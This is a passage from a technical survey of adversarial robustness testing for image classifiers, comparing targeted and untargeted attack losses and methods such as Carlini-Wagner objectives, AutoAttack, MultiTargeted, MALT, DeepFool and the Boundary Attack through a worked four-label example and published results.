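The first term is the target-versus-rest margin with its sign reversed. The loss keeps falling after the target takes the lead, until the lead reaches the confidence threshold κ (kappa). After that the loss is constant, so the search can improve only by shrinking the change to the input. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's standard setting, the loss becomes flat at the decision boundary.

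In the example, the shortest change that gives C a lead of κ goes straight up to x₂ = (2 + κ)/4. For κ = 0 this is 0.5, and for κ = 0.8 it is 0.7, the edge of the budget. A threshold of κ = 1 would require 0.75, which is outside the budget, so the test would fail even though part of C's region lies within it. A tester who uses a threshold should therefore record separately whether the search reached the target label and whether it reached the required lead.

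In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues plotted the paths of four such searches with κ = 1 and "harvestman", a spider-like animal, as the target. Inside the target's decision region they drew a smaller region where the lead is at least κ. Each search first moved the image into this inner region and then only reduced the size of the change. They also compared thresholds of 0.01, 1 and infinity (as confident as possible) and found that higher confidence required larger changes.

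The threshold κ changes what the test input represents. With κ = 0, the input is a near-tie between the target and another label, so its distance from the seed indicates how far away the target's region is, provided that the search did well. With a large κ, the input lies inside that region and is better evidence of what the classifier accepts as a strong example of the target, but its distance from the seed overstates the distance to the boundary. The larger change also makes it harder to defend the claim that the input keeps the seed's true label.

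The threshold κ is a difference between logits, so it doesn't fix a probability. With four labels, a lead of 0.8 can correspond to a probability between 0.43 and 0.69, depending on how the other labels share the rest. At (0, 0.7), the probability is 0.61. The threshold's effect also depends on the scale of the logits. If the example's logits are 20 times as large, C leads by 0.8 as soon as x₂ reaches 0.51, just past the boundary. Two classifiers that make identical decisions can therefore need very different inputs to reach the same κ.

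### Targeted DLR

Croce and Hein adapted their scale-free loss to a chosen label by dividing the target-versus-correct margin by a gap between logits:

targeted DLR = (z(t) − z(y)) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits).

If the targeted loss used the denominator of ordinary DLR, it would be constant wherever the classifier is right and the target is in third place. C is third at the seed, so the loss would be (0 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −1 there and at nearby inputs. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but the formula then needs at least four labels.

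At the seed, the denominator is 2 − (0 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so targeted DLR is −1/2.5 = −0.4 for B and −2/2.5 = −0.8 for C. B's value is closer to zero because B scores higher at the seed, but B's region is outside the budget and C's is partly inside. Targeted DLR ranks the labels by their current scores, and the label with the higher score may not be the one a search can reach.

Choosing C as the target also corrects the direction of the search. At the seed, untargeted DLR has a gradient of (0.5, −1), which moves the input away from C, while targeted DLR with target C has a gradient of (0, 0.96), which moves it straight up into C's region.

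Because the numerator contains only the target and the correct label, a positive value doesn't guarantee that the classifier returns the target. At (1.5, 0.55), targeted DLR for C is 0.2/2 = 0.1, but the classifier returns B. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, needed a loss with a reliable sign, because their method looks for the smallest change that satisfies a condition on that sign. They replaced the numerator with the highest other logit minus the target's logit, so the result is negative only when the classifier returns the target. At (1.5, 0.55) it is 0.3/2 = 0.15, and the positive value shows that the classifier doesn't return C. Croce and Hein's version is adequate for their purpose, since they aim at particular labels only to find any misclassification.

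### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The preference for logit differences in targeted tests owes much to an experiment from 2017. Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. They replaced the condition "the classifier returns t" with a function f that was meant to be zero or less exactly when the condition holds, and minimised

size of the change + c × f,

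where the constant c sets the weight of the second term.

They tried seven versions of f. In the table below, P is the highest other probability minus p(t), and M is the highest other logit minus z(t). Both are negative when the classifier predicts the target. The notation [v]⁺ means v if v is positive and zero otherwise, and softplus(v) = log(1 + eᵛ) is a smooth version of [v]⁺. The results are for random targets on handwritten digits, with pixel values clipped to the allowed range after every step. Distances are Euclidean, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

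| Name | Formula as printed | In words | Success rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − (−log p(t)) | Cross-entropy on the target, shifted | 100% | 4.11 |
| f2 | [P]⁺ | Gap in probability | 74% | 15.06 |
| f3 | softplus(P) − log 2 | Smoothed gap in probability | 74% | 15.84 |
| f4 | [0.5 − p(t)]⁺ | Shortfall of the target from one half | 71% | 7.60 |
| f5 | −log(2p(t) − 2) | Logarithm of a rescaled target probability | 100% | 3.47 |
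| f6 | [M]⁺ | Gap in logits | 100% | 3.41 |
| f7 | softplus(M) − log 2 | Smoothed gap in logits | 100% | 3.43 |

Two of the printed formulas can't be what the experiment used. Minimising f1 as written would make the target less likely, so its sign must be reversed. f5 takes the logarithm of 2p(t) − 2, which is never positive because a probability can't exceed 1, so its good result is little evidence about any particular formula. f4 is usable but stricter than the stated condition, because the classifier can return the target with a probability below half. At (0.9, 0.51) in the example, the classifier returns C with a probability of only 0.35, so f4 is still positive.

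For each of 1,000 random images, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c, chosen by binary search, and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. They also compared three ways of keeping pixel values valid: clipping the pixels after each step, clipping them inside the function being minimised, and rewriting each pixel in terms of a new variable that always gives a valid value. The logit gap f6 succeeded every time with all three. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, so they printed only the results for digits.

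The mean distances cover only successful searches, so they can make an objective that often fails look better than it is. With the new variable, the probability gap f2 had a mean distance of 3.22, compared with 3.47 for the logit gap. But f2 succeeded on only 44% of the images, and its average leaves out the failures, which probably included the harder cases. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but this is true only among the objectives that always succeeded. Its changes were about a fifth larger than those of the logit gap, whereas searches with f2, f3 and f4 often failed.

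Carlini and Wagner trace the poor results to the fixed weight c. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a line from an image to its altered version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the image and steep near the boundary. For the search to make any progress at the start, c must be large enough for c × f to outweigh the penalty for a larger change. Near the boundary, the same c gives the size of the change almost no influence on the search. For f4, the average c was about a million.

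With the example's logits multiplied by 20, the slope of C's probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the seed and 20 at the boundary point (0, 0.5). If the penalty on the change rises by 1 for each unit of distance, the weight c must exceed about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the search to start, although 0.05 would be enough at the boundary. The slope of the logit gap is 80 at both points, so one moderate weight works throughout.

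This explanation fits f4, and it should extend to f2 and f3, which also use plain probabilities, although Carlini and Wagner don't discuss them. They do apply it to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there because the logarithm divides the slope of the probability by the probability, which cancels the flattening at the start. This cancellation is consistent with cross-entropy's 100% success rate but doesn't explain its larger distances.

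The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its networks were not trained against altered inputs, and its search balanced two terms, whereas most later tests fix a limit on the size of the change and take steps of a set length. The choice between logits and probabilities matters much less when there is no weight to balance. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which also targeted a fixed wrong label, the success rates for logits and probabilities were within half a percentage point of each other.

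The perfect success rates haven't carried over to every network either. Rony and colleagues ran an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on four digit classifiers. It succeeded on more than 99% of images for three of them and on fewer than 3% for the fourth, a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Raising the number of steps from 9,000 to 90,000 made almost no difference. Their own method, which adjusts the weight at every step instead of fixing it for a whole run, succeeded on every image with 1,000 steps. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the weight may not explain the whole gap.

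### Choosing the target

A targeted success rate depends on how the targets are chosen as well as on the search. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, when pixel values were clipped after each step, f4 succeeded on 100% of images with the easiest wrong label as the target, 71% with a random one and 35% with the hardest. The logit gap, f6, succeeded on 100% in all three cases. A weak objective can therefore reach a 100% success rate if the tester chooses easy targets.

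Targeting the runner-up, the wrong label with the highest score at the seed, is almost the same as running an untargeted test. As long as that label remains the runner-up and the classifier is right, the target-versus-rest margin and the untargeted margin loss have the same value and gradient. In the example, both searches move right from the seed towards B, reach the edge of the budget at (0.7, 0) and fail, missing C. They would behave differently only if another label became the runner-up on the way, because only the untargeted search would switch to it.

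A successful test that targets the runner-up label may also be of little interest, because classifiers with many labels often have several for similar things, and these tend to get similar scores on the same input. In one of Mackowiak and colleagues' classifiers, the expected uncertainty between "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" is about 20% for an image labelled "tabby cat". A test that changes the prediction from one to the other has found a distinction that people might also struggle to make.

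**A random label.** Chen and colleagues draw the target uniformly from the wrong labels, as Carlini and Wagner do for their average case. This keeps the tester from choosing favourable targets, and search methods can be compared fairly if each receives the same ones. The test is also stricter than an untargeted one, which accepts any wrong label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues' untargeted search needed 1,000 queries to fool the classifier on 70% to 90% of images with an average change of about 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The targeted search needed 2,000 to 5,000. Part of that gap may arise because the targeted search starts from an arbitrary image of the target label and can get stuck.

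The average also hides differences between pairs. In the example, a perfect search with random targets would succeed a third of the time, because it would always reach C and never reach B or D within the budget.

Choosing the least likely label, the one with the lowest score at the seed, produces the most striking errors when it works, because that label is usually very unlike the input. In the example, this rule selects D, which has no decision region, so the search cannot succeed. It does stop at once, because the target-versus-correct margin is −3 everywhere and its gradient is therefore zero.

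Other losses can appear to make progress towards D. Moving down and to the left lowers the scores of B and C, which gives D a larger share of the probability. The target cross-entropy falls from 3.44 towards 3.05 but never goes below 3.05, because A always keeps about 95% of the probability that A and D share. Targeted DLR is more misleading. It rises from −1.2 for D at the seed to −0.24 at (0, −5), because C's falling score enlarges the denominator, and it can get arbitrarily close to zero without D gaining on A. A steadily improving loss is therefore not evidence that the target has a decision region.

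**Trying every wrong label** avoids having to choose a target, but the computation grows with the number of labels. For digits, Carlini and Wagner illustrated all 90 ordered pairs of different labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they sampled 100 targets at random and used the easiest and hardest of those to estimate the easiest and hardest overall. Croce and Hein instead take the nine wrong labels with the highest scores at the seed, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet. Such a shortlist can leave out a low-scoring label whose score rises quickly. In the example, a shortlist of one label would contain only B, and C would be included only if the shortlist had at least two.

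The tester can also choose the target by its consequences. Carlini and Wagner give the example of malware that stays harmful after a slight modification but is labelled "benign", which defeats the purpose of the classifier. The direction matters, because labelling a harmless file "malware" is a different failure with different consequences. Every seed must therefore come from one label and every search must aim for the other. The target-versus-rest margin suits this test best, because under the target-versus-correct margin an escape to a third label would count as a success without producing the error in question. A high success rate shows a specific danger, but a low one does not show how easily the same seeds could receive some other wrong label.

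## Trying every target to find any misclassification

A tester who will accept any wrong label can still run one targeted search for each wrong label and count every error that turns up. If each search were perfect, the result would be the same as that of a perfect untargeted search:

max over inputs of [max over wrong labels i of (z(i) − z(y))] = max over wrong labels i of [max over inputs of (z(i) − z(y))],

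where the inputs are those within the budget. To see why, picture a table with a row for every allowed input, a column for every wrong label, and z(i) − z(y) in each cell. The left side takes the largest entry in each row and then the largest of those. The right side does the same by columns. Both arrive at the largest entry in the table.

The two methods differ in practice because gradient search stops at a local optimum, where no small step improves the loss, even if a better input lies elsewhere within the budget.

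In the four-label example, an untargeted search on the margin loss moves toward the runner-up, B, and reaches the edge of the budget at (0.7, 0), where the loss is −0.3. Any further step leaves the disc and is projected back to the same point, so the search finds no error. A search targeting C reaches (0, 0.7), where C leads A by 0.8. The highest margins over A within the budget are −0.3 for B, 0.8 for C and −3 for D, so the untargeted optimum is 0.8.

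The failure comes from the choice of loss, since untargeted testing can succeed here with cross-entropy. One cross-entropy step of length 0.7 reaches (0.39, 0.58), where C scores 2.3 and the classifier is wrong. If the logits are multiplied by 20, however, the cross-entropy step also moves toward B and fails.

Testers often run a search several times from random starting points, and call each run a restart. Inside the disc, the margin loss forms a valley with one slope rising towards B and the other towards C, and a search climbs whichever slope it starts on. C's slope covers about 28% of the disc. If starting points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, three restarts would find the error 63% of the time and ten would find it 96% of the time, whereas a search aimed at C finds it from any starting point.

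### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into a method called MultiTargeted. It spends its restarts on different targets:

1. Choose a wrong label t and a random starting point within the budget.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise z(t) − z(y), returning to the budget whenever a step leaves it.
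3. Check the classifier's label after every step, and stop if it is wrong.
4. If the steps run out, choose the next wrong label and start again.

An escape to a third label counts as a success, since any error will do, so the target-versus-correct margin is enough here.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the optimum if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the budget, the budget is a convex set (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and there is at least one restart for each wrong label. Each difference z(t) − z(y) is then also linear, so it has no local maximum lower than its highest value in the budget, and gradient search can climb to that value. The proof assumes that the search has enough steps to get there. The four-label example meets all three conditions, and three restarts are enough, although the one aimed at D does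 not help.

One experiment measured how often the ordinary untargeted search fails, using a million random linear classifiers with three labels and a single number as input. When an error existed, the search found it 96.16% of the time with two restarts. It always succeeded when both wrong labels were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. The method is therefore weakest on classifiers with few errors to find, which testers most need to check carefully.

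Neural networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues give examples where the ordinary search does better than MultiTargeted. But networks trained on altered inputs (adversarial training) tend to behave almost linearly near ordinary images. On four such CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted with one restart per target found more errors than an ordinary search with hundreds of restarts. Extra restarts barely helped the ordinary search, which suggests that for some images very few starting points lead to an error.

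On ImageNet, the choice of search also changed how two networks compared. A network with extra layers meant to remove noise seemed more robust than the standard version under ordinary search, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

In 2019, the method also led several public leaderboards where researchers competed to lower the robust accuracy of a fixed network. The table gives the robust accuracies from that paper. The ordinary search and MultiTargeted used the same number of gradient steps, and the combined search used about 11% more.

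| Network | Ordinary search | MultiTargeted | Combined search | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab, handwritten digits | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.42% |
| MadryLab, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.44% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point. On digits, the ordinary search did best once Gowal and colleagues had tuned it and given it 1,800 restarts. They measured how much the gradients varied around test images and found that the digit network was far from linear, so varying the starting point mattered more than varying the target.

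### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, also uses targets to look for any misclassification. Two of its four searches are targeted, but any wrong label counts as an error.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR**, the scale-free loss for a chosen label, makes a run of 100 steps for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest at the seed.
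- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as flat and moves towards it. It also tries nine targets.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB partly to save computation, because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every label's logit at every step. They chose the targeted version of DLR mainly because it worked better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points. On one network, robust accuracy was 48.41% with untargeted DLR and 35.93% with targeted DLR.

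The targeted search had nine runs and the untargeted one had five, so the comparison wasn't quite even. Four more runs probably wouldn't close the larger gaps, since Gowal and colleagues gained little from extra restarts. Untargeted DLR can also push the input away from the third-highest label, as it does in the four-label example, so part of the improvement may come from replacing a poor loss. On digits, however, untargeted DLR did better on six of nine networks.

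Each search's contribution depends heavily on the network. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Each network is labeled with the first author's name from the paper that proposed it.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
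| Wang (less robust of two), CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Madry, digits | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the Carmon network, targeted DLR missed only one of the errors that the other three searches found in 10,000 images. A tester who used cross-entropy alone on the Wang network would have reported more than twice its true robustness. On the Xiao network, targeted FAB found no errors, while Square Attack did better than every gradient method, a sign that the network's gradients were misleading.

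Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four. Across the 49 deterministic networks (those that always give the same answer to the same input), it was at most 12 points behind the best single search, while targeted FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and cross-entropy 89. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy untargeted because it is widely used and worked best on defences that add randomness to the classifier.

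### The cost of a thousand labels

On ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only nine of the 999 wrong labels. Each step of Auto-PGD needs one forward pass through the network to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient. At 100 steps per target, trying all 999 would take 199,800 passes for a single image. Testers therefore have to leave out most labels and choose which ones to target.

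Gao and colleagues' minimum-margin attack targets only the wrong labels with the highest probability at the seed. It starts with the most probable one and searches for an input that the classifier gives that label, using the unscaled logit difference and an adaptive step size. If that search fails, it tries the next most probable label. It stops at the first misclassification or after a set number of targets, usually three or five.

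Trying only the top three labels found 99.13% as many errors as trying every label on CIFAR-10, and 99.49% as many on CIFAR-100. It took 33.58% of the computing time on CIFAR-10 and 3.11% on CIFAR-100, where there are 99 wrong labels to try. Stopping at the first error saved even more time.

Gao and colleagues also compared the minimum-margin attack with AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack, with its usual targeted searches, gave a robust accuracy of 46.12%. The minimum-margin attack gave 46.69% with three targets and 20 steps each, in about 2% of the time. With nine targets and 100 steps, it used only targeted gradient searches and matched the 46.12% from AutoAttack's whole set of attacks.

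Shortlists of this kind do miss errors on real images, however. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, found ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but a search aimed at the label with the 18th or 52nd highest score succeeded. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong labels and gives each the score

(z(t) − z(y)) / length of (∇z(t) − ∇z(y)).

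The numerator is how far the target's logit is behind, and the denominator is how fast that gap can close. MALT then searches for the nine labels whose scores are closest to zero. In the four-label example, B gets −1/1 = −1 and C gets −2/4 = −0.5, so C ranks first even though B has the higher logit, and a shortlist of one label would now contain the right one, C.

Melamed and colleagues report that in all their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT found an error on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several others. They count 1,900 passes for MALT on an image where every search fails, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

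Most of that saving comes from dropping AutoAttack's other three searches rather than from the choice of targets. The ranking adds 100 passes to a nine-target search, while dropping the other searches removes 7,927, including 5,000 from Square Attack. That is reasonable for a network with informative gradients, but on one like the Xiao network, it would remove the search that found the most errors.

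### Changing the loss during a search

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) uses no targets. It runs one untargeted search and changes the loss partway through, for example from cross-entropy to the margin loss after 50 of 100 steps. In the four-label example, the cross-entropy stage brings C ahead of B, and the margin-loss stage then brings C ahead of the correct label.

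The paper illustrates the method with a similar classifier that has two input numbers and three labels. The margin search gets stuck on one label, while the cross-entropy search reaches another. This can't happen with the printed budget of 0.4, because the nearest misclassified input is 0.50 from the seed, but it does happen with a budget of 0.6.

The tests on real networks are better evidence. On all 25 adversarially trained networks, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy more than using either loss for all 100 steps. Compared with the better of the two, the average reduction was 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss to DLR made almost no difference, presumably because both losses favour the current runner-up class.

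Five of the CIFAR-10 networks also appear in Croce and Hein's study, so the two approaches can be compared directly. An untargeted search that used cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR in turn left robust accuracy 0.31 to 0.95 points higher than targeted DLR, but it took 100 steps per image instead of up to 900. On the Engstrom network, for example, robust accuracy was 52.65% under untargeted DLR with five restarts, 50.27% under the alternating search and 49.32% under targeted DLR. Improving the untargeted search therefore gave most of the benefit of trying nine targets.

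### Robustness benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes its robust accuracies from that leaderboard and notes that they measure resistance to untargeted attacks, and that targeted evaluations are less common. The standard procedure thus still uses targets, but the published accuracies don't show which wrong labels the searches reached.

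Papers that report an AutoAttack result don't always run the same test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four searches, including the two targeted ones, on 1,024 validation images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which it estimates raises robust accuracy by about 0.5% compared with the leaderboard. That increase is as large as many of the differences between the methods in this section. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports AutoAttack alongside ordinary gradient search and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so readers can at least see how much the result depends on the search.

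*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that robust accuracy is sensitive to an attack's settings and the details of its code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues built AttackBench to make attacks easier to compare (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025). It runs different implementations under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best known result. The researchers blame unreliable evaluations on mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computation.

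Xie and colleagues' results provide a fairly direct test of whether targeted searches still matter for strong models. Their two-stage untargeted attack first optimises the probability of either the correct label or the runner-up, then the difference between the two. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, it matched or beat AutoAttack on three and was at most 0.4 points behind on the other seven, while taking about 3% of the running time.

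They then added Auto-PGD with nine targets. On the 29 leading models they tested, this lowered robust accuracy by between 0.05 and 0.52 points, and by less than 0.2 on most of them. The combined test was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on every model and took a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, the targeted search was the most useful single addition to the two-stage attack, ahead of any second untargeted search. But adding it didn't change the models' ranking on any of the three data sets.

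The gap is wider when the untargeted search is weaker. On the ImageNet model ConvNeXt-L, Auto-PGD with the margin loss gave a robust accuracy of 58.59%, compared with 56.42% for AutoAttack. Most of that difference doesn't come from using targets, since the two-stage untargeted attack reached 56.53% without any. On these models, targeted searches mostly compensate for a poor untargeted search, and they lower robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point when added to a good one.

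Targets may help even less when a tester can't compute gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared three kinds of search that use only the classifier's outputs: untargeted searches, searches with a target supplied in advance, and searches that settle on a target early. On a standard ImageNet network, committing to a target helped with images of medium difficulty. On two adversarially trained networks, there was no statistically significant difference. Most images on the larger of these were either misclassified within 100 attempts or never misclassified, and the images that were never misclassified were nearly the same for all three kinds of search. But the experiment used only 50 images, so each accounts for two percentage points, and it couldn't have detected gains as small as those that Xie and colleagues measured.

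## Distances to the different wrong labels

With a fixed budget, a test ends in success or failure. A tester can also drop the budget and look for the smallest change that works, which gives a distance. The distance to a label is the length of the shortest change to the seed that makes the classifier return that label. A targeted test estimates this distance for one wrong label, so a full set of targeted tests estimates one distance per wrong label. An untargeted test estimates only the smallest of them:

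untargeted distance = min over wrong labels t of (distance to t).

In the four-label example, C's region begins 0.5 above the seed (0, 0) and B's begins 1 to its right. D has no region, so its distance is infinite. The untargeted distance is 0.5, the distance to C, and it doesn't show that B is twice as far away or that D cannot be reached. The runner-up is B, even though C is nearer.

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. For a tester who wants only the smallest distance, an untargeted attack is just a shortcut, but it does not measure the distances to the other wrong labels.

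### The linear formula and DeepFool

If the logits are linear functions of the input, a short formula gives the distance from the seed to the inputs where a wrong label t ties with the correct label y:

distance to the tie = (z(y) − z(t)) / length of (∇z(t) − ∇z(y)).

This is the ratio MALT uses to rank targets, apart from the sign. It divides how far t is behind by how fast the gap can close. The ratio is 1 for B, 0.5 for C and infinite (3/0) for D. Multiplying every logit by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 20, so the distance doesn't change.

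The denominator depends on how the test measures distance. If the budget limits the largest change to any single input number, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference replaces its Euclidean length. This can change which label is nearest. Suppose the scores for labels P and Q are both 1 below the correct label's score. Changing one particular pixel by 1 unit closes P's gap by 1, while changing any of 100 pixels by 1 unit closes Q's gap by 0.05. In Euclidean length, P is at distance 1 and Q is at 1/0.5 = 2. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, P remains at 1 but Q is at 1/5 = 0.2, because all 100 pixels can change at once.

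A tie between the target and the correct label isn't always on the edge of the target's region, because a third label may score higher there. Suppose the seed is instead (0, 1), which the classifier correctly labels C. The formula gives a distance of 0.73 to B, but the tie is at about (0.18, 0.29), where B and C both score 1.18 and A scores 2. The nearest input at which B shares the highest score is the corner (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 away. With linear logits, the formula is exact for the nearest wrong label, because any third label that scored higher at the tie would have tied with the correct label closer to the seed. For the other wrong labels, the formula gives only a lower bound.

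Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the formula to neural networks, whose logits are roughly linear over short distances. Their untargeted search works as follows:

1. Compute every label's logit and gradient at the current input.
2. Treat the logits as linear and use the formula to find the wrong label with the nearest tie.
3. Move to that tie.
4. Repeat until the classifier's label changes.

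The search can stop exactly on the boundary, so it ends by lengthening the total change by 2% to cross it. In the example, one step leads to (0, 0.5), and the extra 2% moves the point to (0, 0.51), where C's score is 2.04.

DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may miss the smallest change. It still found smaller changes than earlier methods did. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. That comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the single-step method used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and so moved many images further than necessary. DeepFool's changes were only slightly smaller than those from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, at 2.3% compared with 2.4% on one CIFAR-10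 network, but it took about a second instead of more than 50.

Later measurements disagree about how small DeepFool's changes to an image are. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found an average distance of 0.85 with their own version of DeepFool and 0.17 with their attack on the easiest target. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) tested the same network with another implementation of DeepFool and reported median squared changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these convert to distances of about 0.13 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A median is usually lower than a mean, but the distance for Carlini and Wagner's attack changed little between the studies while DeepFool's fell more than sixfold, so the different implementation probably explains most of DeepFool's drop.

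### Measuring distance from labels alone

A tester who sees only the returned label has no logits to put into the formula, but can use the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, which starts with an input that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the seed. An untargeted run starts from random noise, and a targeted run starts from an image that the classifier gives the target label. Each step makes a small random move that keeps the same distance from the seed, then a small move towards the seed. The search keeps a move only if the label is still wrong or, in a targeted run, still the target.

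The sideways moves also show how flat the boundary is. Near a flat boundary, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the search shortens its steps. The search ends when even tiny moves toward the original input restore the correct label.

On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. But it found distances similar to those from gradient methods, and it works where gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation, a training method that greatly enlarges a network's logits, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Yet it moved the boundary only 8% further away on digits and about 50% further on CIFAR-10, as measured with the Boundary Attack.

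HopSkipJumpAttack, from Chen and colleagues, needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack because it also uses the random changes that the Boundary Attack discards. It uses the same procedure for targeted and untargeted tests, except for the rule about which labels are acceptable. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a two-label classifier, a version with access to true gradients converges to an input where the straight line from the seed meets the boundary at a right angle.

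The nearest boundary input has this property, but other boundary inputs can have it too. In the example, the line from the seed meets A's boundary at a right angle at both (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). An untargeted search that started from (3, 0) would settle at (1, 0) and report a distance of 1, twice the true value. Searches on real networks can also settle at different points. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two clearly different changes of about the same size.

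### The nearest, average and furthest labels

Carlini and Wagner measured three distances for each image. They attacked every wrong label and recorded the distances to the easiest (best case) and the hardest (worst case). They also attacked one wrong label chosen at random (average case). All of these attacks succeeded, so no failures had to be left out of the averages.

| Measure and data set | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
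|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length, digits | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| Euclidean length, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Euclidean length, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| Number of pixels changed, digits | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| Number of pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| Number of pixels changed, ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| Largest change to a pixel, digits | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
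| Largest change to a pixel, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| Largest change to a pixel, ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

An untargeted distance covers only the easiest wrong label, and how much farther away the other labels are depends heavily on the measure. On ImageNet, the hardest label is 2.5 times as far away as the easiest when distance is the largest change to any pixel, but more than 100 times as far when distance is the number of pixels changed.

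The spread is widest on ImageNet under all three measures. This may be partly because ImageNet has more labels, and the gap between the smallest and largest distances tends to grow as more labels are compared. The ImageNet extremes come from a sample of 100 targets, so the full spread is probably wider still. The CIFAR-10 spread is probably slightly too wide, because the network misclassifies about 20% of the images, and the easiest target for those images requires no change. If the average distance for the easiest target includes them, as the paper's description implies, leaving them out would raise it from 0.17 to about 0.21.

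Brendel and colleagues found a similar pattern. With the Boundary Attack, the median distance to a chosen label was 1.3 times the untargeted distance on digits, 2.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 times on VGG-19, an ImageNet network. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the ratios were 1.5, 2.0 and 3.2. Each distance is an upper bound, because a better search might find a shorter change, so the best estimate uses the smallest value that any method found. For VGG-19, that gives a ratio of about 5.5.

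### Do higher resolutions bring the labels closer together?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied whether the extra distance to a chosen wrong label, compared with any wrong label, shrinks as images get larger. Comparing digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can't settle this because they also differ in content and number of labels. The researchers therefore shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the inputs range from 12,288 to 480,000 numbers.

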